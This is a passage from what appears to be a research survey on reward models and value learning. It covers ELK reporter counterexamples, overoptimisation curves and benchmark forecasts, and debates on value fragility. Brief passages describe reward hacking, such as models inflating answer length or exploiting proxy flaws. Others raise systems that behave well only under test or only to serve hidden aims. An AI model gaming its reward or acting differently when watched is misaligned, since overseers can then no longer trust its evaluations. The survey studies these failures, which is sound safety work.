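Another option is to change how the reporter is trained. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the idea that a simulator would ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter whose answers vary without tracking the truth, because it uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

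Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find the simulator or the direct translator, though they find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural solution. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so one consistent counterexample is enough to rule a method out. An agreement test gives the same result for both reporters, whichever is more likely, so confidence that g is the translator has to come from somewhere else.

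### What behaviour leaves open

Observing people instead of relying on their answers would not reveal their values, however much we observed. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner to turn rewards into actions. This holds even for an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The resulting mistakes can be serious, because whatever such an observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the regret at least half of the largest possible.

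One argument against relying on simplicity is that some absurd accounts of a person's behaviour are very short. In one, the person wants nothing and follows fixed rules; in another, the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do. Either is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. A reasonable account has to include far more. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods. The account must class this effect as a bias, not a taste, and give its strength for wine and for chocolate.

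This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A reasonable account of the behaviour could be very complicated and still be the shortest one. But their result that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The usual reply is to make an assumption about how rational people are. A common one is noisy rationality, under which people choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The Bradley-Terry model applies this to two answers, so a 95% preference for one answer implies that its value is about 3 points higher. Someone who assumed that people tend to pick the worse answer would infer from the same data that its value is about 3 points lower. We reject that inference because of what we believe about people, and more comparisons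 of the same kind wouldn't rule it out.

Noisy rationality fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the mistake is then modelled as a preference. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences. Others start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann think some such assumption is unavoidable, but they are hopeful because people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and lapses. People must therefore share assumptions that a system could use, and perhaps a few would be enough. But a wrong assumption can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

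An agreement test needs the more limited assumption that people's answers are close to f on nearly all the tested cases. Developers face a further difficulty when they must infer a trained system's values from its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a system can tell tests from use, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

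### How people can improve the standard

The defence of human judgement is that a tester doesn't have to accept people's first answers. People can think longer, get help and correct one another, and each of these can reduce s as well as ν.

Better instructions make raters agree more often. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, told raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. *Cheems* has two people judge each prompt independently, requires 90% agreement, and has them discuss their differences. Serious differences they can't resolve go to other teams and finally to the developers. These discussions follow written guidelines instead of personal judgement, so the labels become more consistent but partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the guidelines.

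The best evidence that people correct actual mistakes comes from experiments on debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, designed so that judges could not already have known the answers. Debate helped human judges, but the results were mixed when language models were the judges. In one setting, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

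These experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that people had improved, but questions of value seldom have known answers. Debate also relies on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges can remove that advantage by favouring whatever supports their existing beliefs.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats people as a source of answers that a larger procedure consults, for example on the small questions at the end of a long debate. The procedure can correct for random errors by asking enough times, but the post also requires it to give a safe result when people are systematically wrong on some questions. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps if people judge the smaller ones better, but a misconception that affects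 many of the smaller questions at once can still carry through to the final answer.

A developer could define f as whatever people would conclude after enough deliberation. That would remove the gap between ideal judgement and value by definition, but a tester can only collect what people conclude after the deliberation they have actually done. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophical proposals of this kind, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, remain underdefined and disputed. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements until the two fit together.

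A tester can at least measure how often deliberation changes people's judgements. Suppose people judge 30,000 cases quickly, then think carefully about a random 299 of them and change none of their answers. With 95% confidence, careful thought would change at most 1% of the quick judgements. At a selection pressure of 300, a 1% rate is still high enough that careful thought could change the judgement in every optimised case. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require people to deliberate on all 30,000 cases without changing an answer, and the test would still miss the mistakes that survive deliberation.

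## What happened when well-scoring reward models were optimised

The bounds describe the worst that can happen when a reward model passes the test. To find out what usually happens, researchers train a reward model, measure its agreement with held-out comparisons, optimise it, and score the results with something they treat as the true value. Many of these experiments use a second reward model, usually a larger one, in place of f, because collecting human judgements for every point on a curve would cost too much. Researchers call this second model the gold model and the reward model under test, our g, the proxy.

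### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised against each proxy, by best-of-m and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold model's score.

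With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In the formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting language model, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The first column of formulas comes from the paper, and the other two columns follow from it.

| Optimiser | Gain in gold score | Peak | Back to the starting level |
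|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-m | d(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | at 4 times the peak's KL divergence |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

For best-of-m, the gold score falls slowly after its peak. If it peaked at 3 nats (about best-of-54), the formula implies that it would return to its starting level at 12 nats (about best-of-440,000). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to m = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to m = 60,000 well. But neither formula can hold for unlimited optimisation, because both fall without limit, while a value function between 0 and 1 can't fall below 0.

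Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the proxy's size, while the coefficient b shrank as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More training comparisons also helped, but no proxy did much better than chance with fewer than about 2,000.

Independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain the fall in f, because Kwa and colleagues proved that heavier optimisation still raises f under such errors. For example, if f and the error follow normal distributions with the same variance, half of every gain in g is a gain in f. For f to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Held-out pairs from the same source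 would not reveal this, because longer answers are better there too.

They also tried a KL penalty. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it affected quality only as stopping training earlier would. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues later got clear benefits from penalties.

### What later curves confirmed and changed

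Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts on the answers as the true value. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-m formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the decline is better established than its exact form. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

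Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* looks for one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then ranked 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the experimenters recorded the highest gold score reached at any m. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% as the comparisons increase from 600 to 300,000.

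With noise-free labels, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and the difference was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. So the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

The paper also explains why growth should be slow. Suppose the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of these is relevant to a new prompt, the developer knows something about roughly 2pM usable answers, and the best of n such draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average. This leads to the limit

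gain in f ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Optimising beyond a divergence of about ln(pM) brings no more gain. The divergence of best-of-m is about ln m − 1, so a developer can let m grow in proportion to the number of training comparisons. The α + Cβ bound likewise allowed m to grow in proportion to the number of test judgements.

This theory explains why the true value has a ceiling, but not why it falls under further optimisation. The proxy in its proof is the best estimate of f that the comparisons allow, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true value. Trained reward models are worse estimates. The experiments also used no human labels, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers the language model had already written instead of training a policy.

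### Benchmark accuracy as a forecast

Developers choosing between reward models usually compare their accuracy on a benchmark. Several groups have checked whether the more accurate reward model leads to the better system.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as f with each of the other nine as g, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised g, scored the result with f, and divided the gain in f's score by the gain from optimising f directly.

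In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) took 13 existing reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2 and used each to train four small language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran every combination three times and treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true value.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write an assessment before choosing between two answers. The researchers measured results by the average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction-following and conversation. Several of these tests have objectively right answers, so this measure of true value depends less on another model's opinion.

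The table gives the correlation between accuracy and the final result, where 1 would be a perfect forecast and 0 no forecast at all.

| Experiment | Optimiser | True value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-m | Another of the ten reward models | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Another of the ten reward models | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | ArmoRM | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
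| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Average of eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The ten reward models in the first experiment differed mainly in how noisy their labels were. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and the language models they started from, which is probably why accuracy was a worse guide in the later experiments.

A reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-m better than those of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues likewise found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-m results but were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could give much worse results if the reward model and the language model came from different model families, however high the reward model scored. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built around individual users' preferences,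 claims that its scores track the results of both methods more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning moves further from ordinary answers. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, test pairs comparing a middling answer with a poor one best predicted best-of-m results, while pairs comparing a top answer with a middling one best predicted reinforcement-learning results. On mathematics questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-m result but only 0.15 with the reinforcement-learning result.

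Using answers written by the language model that the developer will optimise did not consistently improve the forecast. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-m and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. Collecting more answers per prompt did improve the forecast, even with the total number of judgements held fixed.

### Why equal accuracy led to unequal results

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving on eight tests only when trained with Qwen3-14B. Its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

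Their explanation is that a reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. The reward model correctly picks the first, but because of the list. An accuracy test counts this as a success, but a language model trained on such choices may learn to write lists.

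Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, check whether the models' stated reasons matched reference reasons. The reasons did not match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's, depending on the benchmark. When they counted only correct choices with matching reasons, the correlation with the final result rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

The evidence for the stricter score is limited. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro also wrote or compiled the reference reasons. RRM-32B's collapse accounts for much of the difference between the stricter score and plain accuracy. When we exclude that model and recalculate from the published figures for the other six, plain accuracy correlates with the results at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to the reward models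 that worked, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure, which a certificate should have caught. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a similar finding that evaluations focused on a reward model's shortcomings predict results better than its average performance does.

A more harmless reason for disappointing results is that training with some reward models is slow. Dividing every score by a thousand would preserve their order, so accuracy would stay the same, but the signal used to train the language model would be a thousand times weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when scores vary little across the answers a language model starts with, f rises slowly during training. A more accurate reward model can therefore give a worse result after the same amount of training, and the best reward model for one language model may be a bad choice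 for another.

Shang and colleagues show that an error in g can even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the mediocre answer is much more likely than the best one at the start. Training on the true values first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer. It then stalls, because the training signal almost vanishes once a single answer dominates. If g wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the probability moves straight to the best one. They prove that the delay from using the true values can be arbitrarily long.

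A similar effect appeared in a task where a program could check the true value. A language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for meeting each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success could teach it both. Sometimes, though, half-rewards worked where the stricter reward failed.

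A low correlation between accuracy and results therefore combines cases where g leads to bad answers with cases where it leads to good answers too slowly. Only the first kind counts against a certificate. Shang and colleagues tried a version of accuracy that doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average, since training rarely moves towards such answers. This version usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

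### Where better agreement did bring better outcomes

Accuracy is still useful. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data. Their best-of-1,000 results gave what they call weak evidence for this.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes. Training with the largest, which had 72 billion parameters, led to the best scores on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot answers, and to mathematics scores about 3% higher than training with a 7-billion-parameter one. With the smaller reward model, the language model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. RewardBench scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a higher score did not always lead to a better ArenaHard result.

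The systems in Lai and colleagues' experiments mostly improved as well. The language model began with an average of 53.9 on the eight tests. Six of the reward models raised it to between 57.6 and 61.7, and the highest result came from the reward model with the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks (tied on one). But a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better language model. Training one 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels alone increased its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, yet the language model trained with it finished at 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the one trained with the original reward model. That language model's score on one mathematics test also fell from 67.6 to 58.3, even though its average across the eight tests rose.

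### Stand-ins for human value

A gold model is itself a reward model and has its own errors. If it overrates long answers, a proxy trained on its labels will probably do so too, and longer answers will count as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to share errors, and that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want. Both problems would make the measured fall in quality too small. But the gold model must also score unusual answers unlike those in its training data, and its errors on these may account for some of the measured fall.

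Asking people to judge the optimised answers only partly solves this problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail in the same cases.

In simulated robotics, the true value can be known exactly. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, described a user's wishes by weights on features such as path length and distance from people. They drew 100 sets of weights at random, then treated some as the user's true weights and all of them as possible estimates. They used each estimate to plan a robot's path and scored the path with the true weights. Across three tasks, the average correlation between the similarity of the two sets of weights and the reward was only 0.41 to 0.56. In some navigation problems, an estimate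 with a similarity of about 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) led to less than a quarter of the reward, on a scale adjusted to run from worst to best. Faulty gold models therefore can't fully explain why close agreement so often fails to predict results. The errors in the estimates were random, though, and no robot learned anything, so the size of the effect may differ for trained reward models.

Nearly all these experiments measure lost quality, such as lower test scores or worse answers. These failures are much milder than those of the catastrophic functions of Cross and colleagues, which the experiments were very unlikely to reveal. If an error occurs in one in a billion answers, best-of-60,000 sampling will produce it on about 0.006% of prompts. Reinforcement learning is also slow to find such errors. In a simplified model of training, Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable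 answers make almost no difference for a limited time. But making the errors a thousand times rarer extends that time by only a fixed amount, so the guarantee runs out if training continues.

Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

### Retraining on the answers a reward model overrates

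If a search can find answers that g overrates, the developer can add them to the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* did this in rounds. Each new training pair marked an overrated answer as rejected and an ordinary answer with an above-average score as preferred. The experimenters added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded.

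Retraining had clearly made this type of error harder to find. It is less certain whether retraining removed the fault or moved it elsewhere, because the experimenters stopped when their own search failed. They searched for answers with a high score and high uncertainty, which they calculated from two reward models. An answer that both models confidently overrated would not have stood out. People also did not confirm that the rejected answers were worse, although the high uncertainty made this likely.

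A developer can also collect new comparisons as training proceeds and replace the reward model regularly. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect from their fitted curve, on the assumption that each new reward model is as good as the first one and covers an equal share of the distance d. With r rounds, the gain in gold score becomes

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln r).

At a fixed distance, going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, while going from nine to ten adds only 0.11·b·d. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes these diminishing gains as a result from Gao and colleagues' analysis, but Gao and colleagues never ran the repeated training and list it as future work. The formula also predicts that r rounds put the peak r times as far away and make it r times as high, which can't hold for every r if value has an upper limit. The new comparisons would come from the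 language model at that point in training, so they would mostly expose errors it already makes fairly often.

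## How likely a bad function is to pass

A developer whose g has passed an agreement test wants to know how likely that g is to be dangerous to optimise. This probability can't be calculated from the theorems on catastrophic functions. Cross and colleagues point out that it requires a prior (a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce), which their model doesn't include.

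Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 900 functions that are safe to optimise, 90 with obvious flaws, and 10 catastrophic ones that are each wrong on one case in a million. A test of 30,000 cases rejects the 90 and accepts the 900, and each catastrophic function has a 97% chance of passing. About 1.1% of the functions that pass are catastrophic, compared with 1% before the test. The test removes the obvious failures, but the remaining risk depends almost entirely on training.

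The result of optimising g also depends on what kind of errors training makes. On the 20-switch railway, suppose all scores are multiples of 0.1, f never exceeds 0.9, and g is wrong in 1 setting in 10,000, or about 105 settings. If every wrong score is equally likely, each has a one in ten chance of being 1.0, so at least one wrong setting almost certainly gets the top score. Unlimited optimisation then picks what is in effect a random setting. If the 105 scores were all too low instead, a single best setting would still rank first unless it was one of them, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Both versions of g have the same disagreement rate β and are equally likely to pass.

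### A single lost value

Yudkowsky's case for fragility rests on examples in which omitting one value ruins the future. Besides the mind without boredom, *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He wasn't sure that such a mind is possible, and he allowed that many omissions would do less damage. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three clearest cases where losing a single quality would remove most of the future's expected value.

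These examples show that one error can be enough, but not how often training would make it. In a comment under the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky compared people who expect a good future without human values to people who expect to win a lottery, because the space of possible goals is large, the target is small and the aim is poor. Another commenter objected that the claim is undefined without a rule for drawing a goal from that space. The objection seems right, and answering it requires the same prior that Cross and colleagues lack.

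Some omissions are also easier for a tester to find than others, because random cases reveal a missing value only if that value varies among the cases. People often have to choose between variety and repetition, so a large test would probably expose a g that gives boredom no weight. But everybody in an ordinary test case is conscious, so a g that gives consciousness no weight could agree with human judgements on every such case.

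### Errors of learning and errors of description

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that learned functions make this kind of error. Someone who describes a face in words may forget to mention nostrils. A system that has learned from many pictures of faces makes different mistakes, and the images it identifies as faces will usually look very much like faces. Grace expects the same of values. The standard examples of omitted values come from a writer who spends an hour imagining what a more careless person might leave out. She guesses that a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from a wide range of situations would come much closer to it, though not all the way.

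In the top-rated reply to her essay, a commenter objected that "close" has no fixed meaning here. Two futures that people regard as similar may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. Another commenter answered that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar, and predicted that vision systems trained on richer data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. The first commenter accepted this for trees but not for values, because nobody knows the right measure of similarity for values or how to check that a system has learned it.

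A third commenter suggested asking whether the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like looks like a cat to people. If it does, the future that a learned value function rates highest might also be good. The commenter then quoted research on searching for the image that most strongly activates neurons in a vision network. Without other constraints, this search tends to find noise and fine, meaningless patterns. This is a serious problem for Grace's analogy, because the errors arose from ordinary training. A network can recognise nearly every face in a collection of photographs and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. The evidence is weaker than it looks in one respect, because a computer can set every pixel of an image freely, whereas a system acting in the world can bring about only some futures.

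Another reply is that a system might behave well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. Training would then not keep that aim close to human values, so there is no reason to expect it to be only slightly wrong. This reply applies more to the language model that developers train with g than to g itself, because g has no behaviour to fake.

Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides wanted to know different things. Grace and her defenders were predicting what would probably happen. Her main critic compared safety research to designing the world's longest bridge. An engineer might infer from millions of earlier bridges that the new one will stand, but would still want a simulation before building it. The critic's standard applies to a certificate, because a favourable guess about training isn't a guarantee. The guess still matters to anyone deciding how much to spend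 on avoiding the risk.

### Time to correct a mistake

In her other argument, Grace grants that g is imperfect and considers how much damage it can do before people replace it. Many powerful processes, including corporations and political competition, already don't match human values exactly, and people use laws and social pressure to push back against them. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems' influence grows. She considers this an open empirical question and isn't convinced that a slightly wrong value function would lead to anything worse than a utopia that falls short of the best one.

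Critics replied that existing organisations are limited mainly by one another. No government has eliminated dissent, but a system stronger than all its rivals together might face no such check. People also need a warning before they can correct a system, but in the city electricity example, g kept rising while human value collapsed. The defence therefore works only if somebody keeps measuring f as optimising power increases.

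### Fragility as a sensitivity

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a review of Grace's essay that the two sides were debating an incomplete question. Fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a change in values, so it depends on which changes we consider and on what process turns values into outcomes. Someone who expects a single system to maximise its value function may call value fragile. Someone who expects many weaker systems that people keep adjusting may deny it, even if both agree on how far g is from f. Turner proposed separate questions:

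- With a given optimisation process, which changes to the values ruin the outcome?
- With a given set of changes, which processes still lead to good outcomes?
- Which systems are people actually going to build?

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, shows that the harm from changing a value function depends heavily on the kind of change. Putting a minus sign in front of the function is essentially a one-bit change, yet optimising the result leads to the worst possible outcome. But if values are represented by something like a smooth function with a single best point, a small change in its parameters moves that point only slightly and loses little value. The proposal predicts that a substantial fraction of the value functions AI systems might actually acquire would lead to catastrophe, and another substantial fraction to good outcomes.

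To compare such changes, suppose each state is a number x between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let f(x) = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)². People rate x = 0.5 highest and both ends 0. The table shows how three changes fare on a test with a tolerance of 0.1 that accepts g only if all 30,000 cases agree. The flipped function is 1 − f, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The spike is at x = 0 and covers one case in a million. g is highest there and within tolerance everywhere else.

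| Learned function g | Chance of passing | Average f in g's top 10% | f after unlimited optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as f | 100% | 0.997 | 1 |
| Peak moved from 0.5 to 0.55 | almost 0 | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Sign flipped | almost 0 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Spike at x = 0 | 97% | 0.997 | 0 |

The minus sign is an alarming example of fragility, but a tester would notice it at once because it makes g wrong on about 93% of cases. The moved peak is nearly harmless, but it also fails, disagreeing with the judgements on 47% of cases. A shift small enough to stay within the tolerance everywhere lowers the value obtained by at most 0.003. If training made only shift errors, passing this test would be excellent evidence that g is safe to optimise. If spikes were common, passing would give almost no evidence that unlimited optimisation is safe, though choosing at random from the top 10% would still be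 safe.

With more dimensions, the direction of a shift also matters. Near its peak, a smooth f typically falls by about λδ² when a state moves a distance δ, where λ measures how much people care about that direction. A shift of 0.05 lowers f by 0.01 if λ is 4 and by 0.25 if λ is 100. A commenter on Turner's review used a model like this to suggest that value would be robust if the states a system can reach differ mainly in directions where λ is small. The commenter also said that the model has a long list of problems. One is that it describes f only near the peak, so it doesn't cover a spike far away.

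### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

A spike looks contrived, and trained networks tend to compute simple functions, so Cross and colleagues consider a simplicity prior the natural choice. The standard version gives a function a weight of about 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. That length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, much as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Cross and colleagues note that the probability of a given function can be made arbitrarily large or small by choosing a suitable machine.

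Suppose a machine outputs one particular catastrophic g unless the program begins with ten 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the program normally. It is still universal, since it can compute anything. A random program begins with ten 1s with probability 1/1,024, so g gets at least 99.9% of the weight. If the machine outputs f by default instead, g gets at most 0.1%. The judgements in a test won't correct the first machine's bias towards g, since f and g will probably agree on all of them.

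Nobody would choose such a machine, but ordinary ones leave a similar uncertainty. On the 20-switch railway, consider functions that equal f except that one setting scores 1. Describing one takes the program for f, plus t bits to say that there is an exception and 20 bits to say which setting it is. Each is therefore 2^(t+20) times less likely than f. There are about 2^20 of them, so together they have about 1/2^t of f's weight, no matter how many switches the railway has. That fraction is about one in a thousand if t is 10 and about one in 10^15 if t is 50, and t depends on the machine. A clean sample of 30,000 cases excludes only the 3% or so of these functions whose exception is a sampled setting.

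A simplicity prior can also favour the wrong function. If people value consciousness, a g that ignores it may have a shorter program than f. If the omission saves 50 bits, the prior makes g about 10^15 times more likely than f, and test cases in which everyone is conscious do not change that ratio. So a simplicity prior may make lost values more likely even if it makes spikes unlikely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of why networks predict new cases well, argues that explanations based on simplicity assume that simpler functions are better. That assumption may hold for image recognition but not for human values.

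### What evidence about training would help

Researchers can replace the imaginary machine with a measurement by choosing a network's parameters at random many times and recording how often each function appears. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier work that found these frequencies differ by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as functions become more complex. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), networks show this preference for simpler functions even before training, and its role varies between kinds of image task. The preference also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, alters the preference, and that the usual preference is not the best one for some tasks.

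*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled definition of simplicity for a network. If simplicity means a short program, the spiked function may be fairly simple, because the instruction "use f, but give its worst state a score of 1" is short. If it means varying slowly from state to state, a narrow spike is very complex. Evidence that networks tend to learn slowly varying functions would therefore be evidence against spikes, but not against a function that varies slowly and omits a value.

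A direct experiment is possible in a small world. A researcher could write down f for all 1,048,576 railway settings, train 1,000 networks on the same sample from different random starting points, and keep those that pass a fresh test. A computer could then find each network's top-scoring setting and look up its human value. If all 1,000 passed and none led to a collision, the rule of three would put the collision rate among passing networks below 0.3% for that design and that f, with 95% confidence. Repeating the experiment with other activation functions would show how much the result depends on the design. Comparing the networks' mistakes would also help, because shared mistakes would suggest a systematic bias in training rather than bad luck.

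It would still be uncertain whether findings from such a world apply to a reward model that scores any text. The existing experiments on reward models don't help much, because they were very unlikely to reveal such rare errors.

### Good answers from language models

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that language models had made one part of the problem look easier. He distinguished between a system understanding what people value, giving developers an explicit function that they can query about any outcome, and caring about that function enough to pursue it. He claimed progress on the second because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones in ways people could inspect, and generally followed the intention behind a request. In one of Yudkowsky's older stories, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the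 wish comes true when an explosion throws her out of it. Barnett thought that a model like GPT-4 would recognize that outcome as bad, and that later models would judge outcomes about as reliably as people.

He argued that researchers at MIRI had expected it to be hard to write down a usable value function as well as to make a system pursue it, and that they should therefore become somewhat more optimistic. He didn't conclude that alignment as a whole is easy or that GPT-4 cares about human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced system to have trouble predicting people's approval. He thinks the hard part is getting the right values into the system's own preferences, which good predictions don't achieve.

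The reply most relevant to agreement tests came from Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who distinguished knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre from identifying something that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it. He said that ordinary people can't do the second directly either, though sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by describing a process of deliberation for the system to follow. He thought that relying instead on a language model's predictions of how such people would reason would probably give much worse results, because small errors in the predictions would grow into large differences in the final recommendations. Barnett thought that the objection underrated the models, and asked Soares to name a specific kind of moral reflection that people can manage and near-term models could not.

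Barnett's evidence weakens the older examples. A function learned from a vast amount of human writing is unlikely to have missed that people dislike repetition or care about consciousness, and a developer can ask it about both. Sound answers to ordinary questions suggest a low β in an agreement test, but they don't show which outcome the model would rate highest among all those a powerful optimiser could reach. Even if the model misjudged only 1 outcome in 1,000, a selection pressure of 1,000 could make every chosen outcome an error. The judgement of a careful person may well be good enough for a system that optimises mildly, but no model or person has shown judgement good enough for one that optimises without limit.
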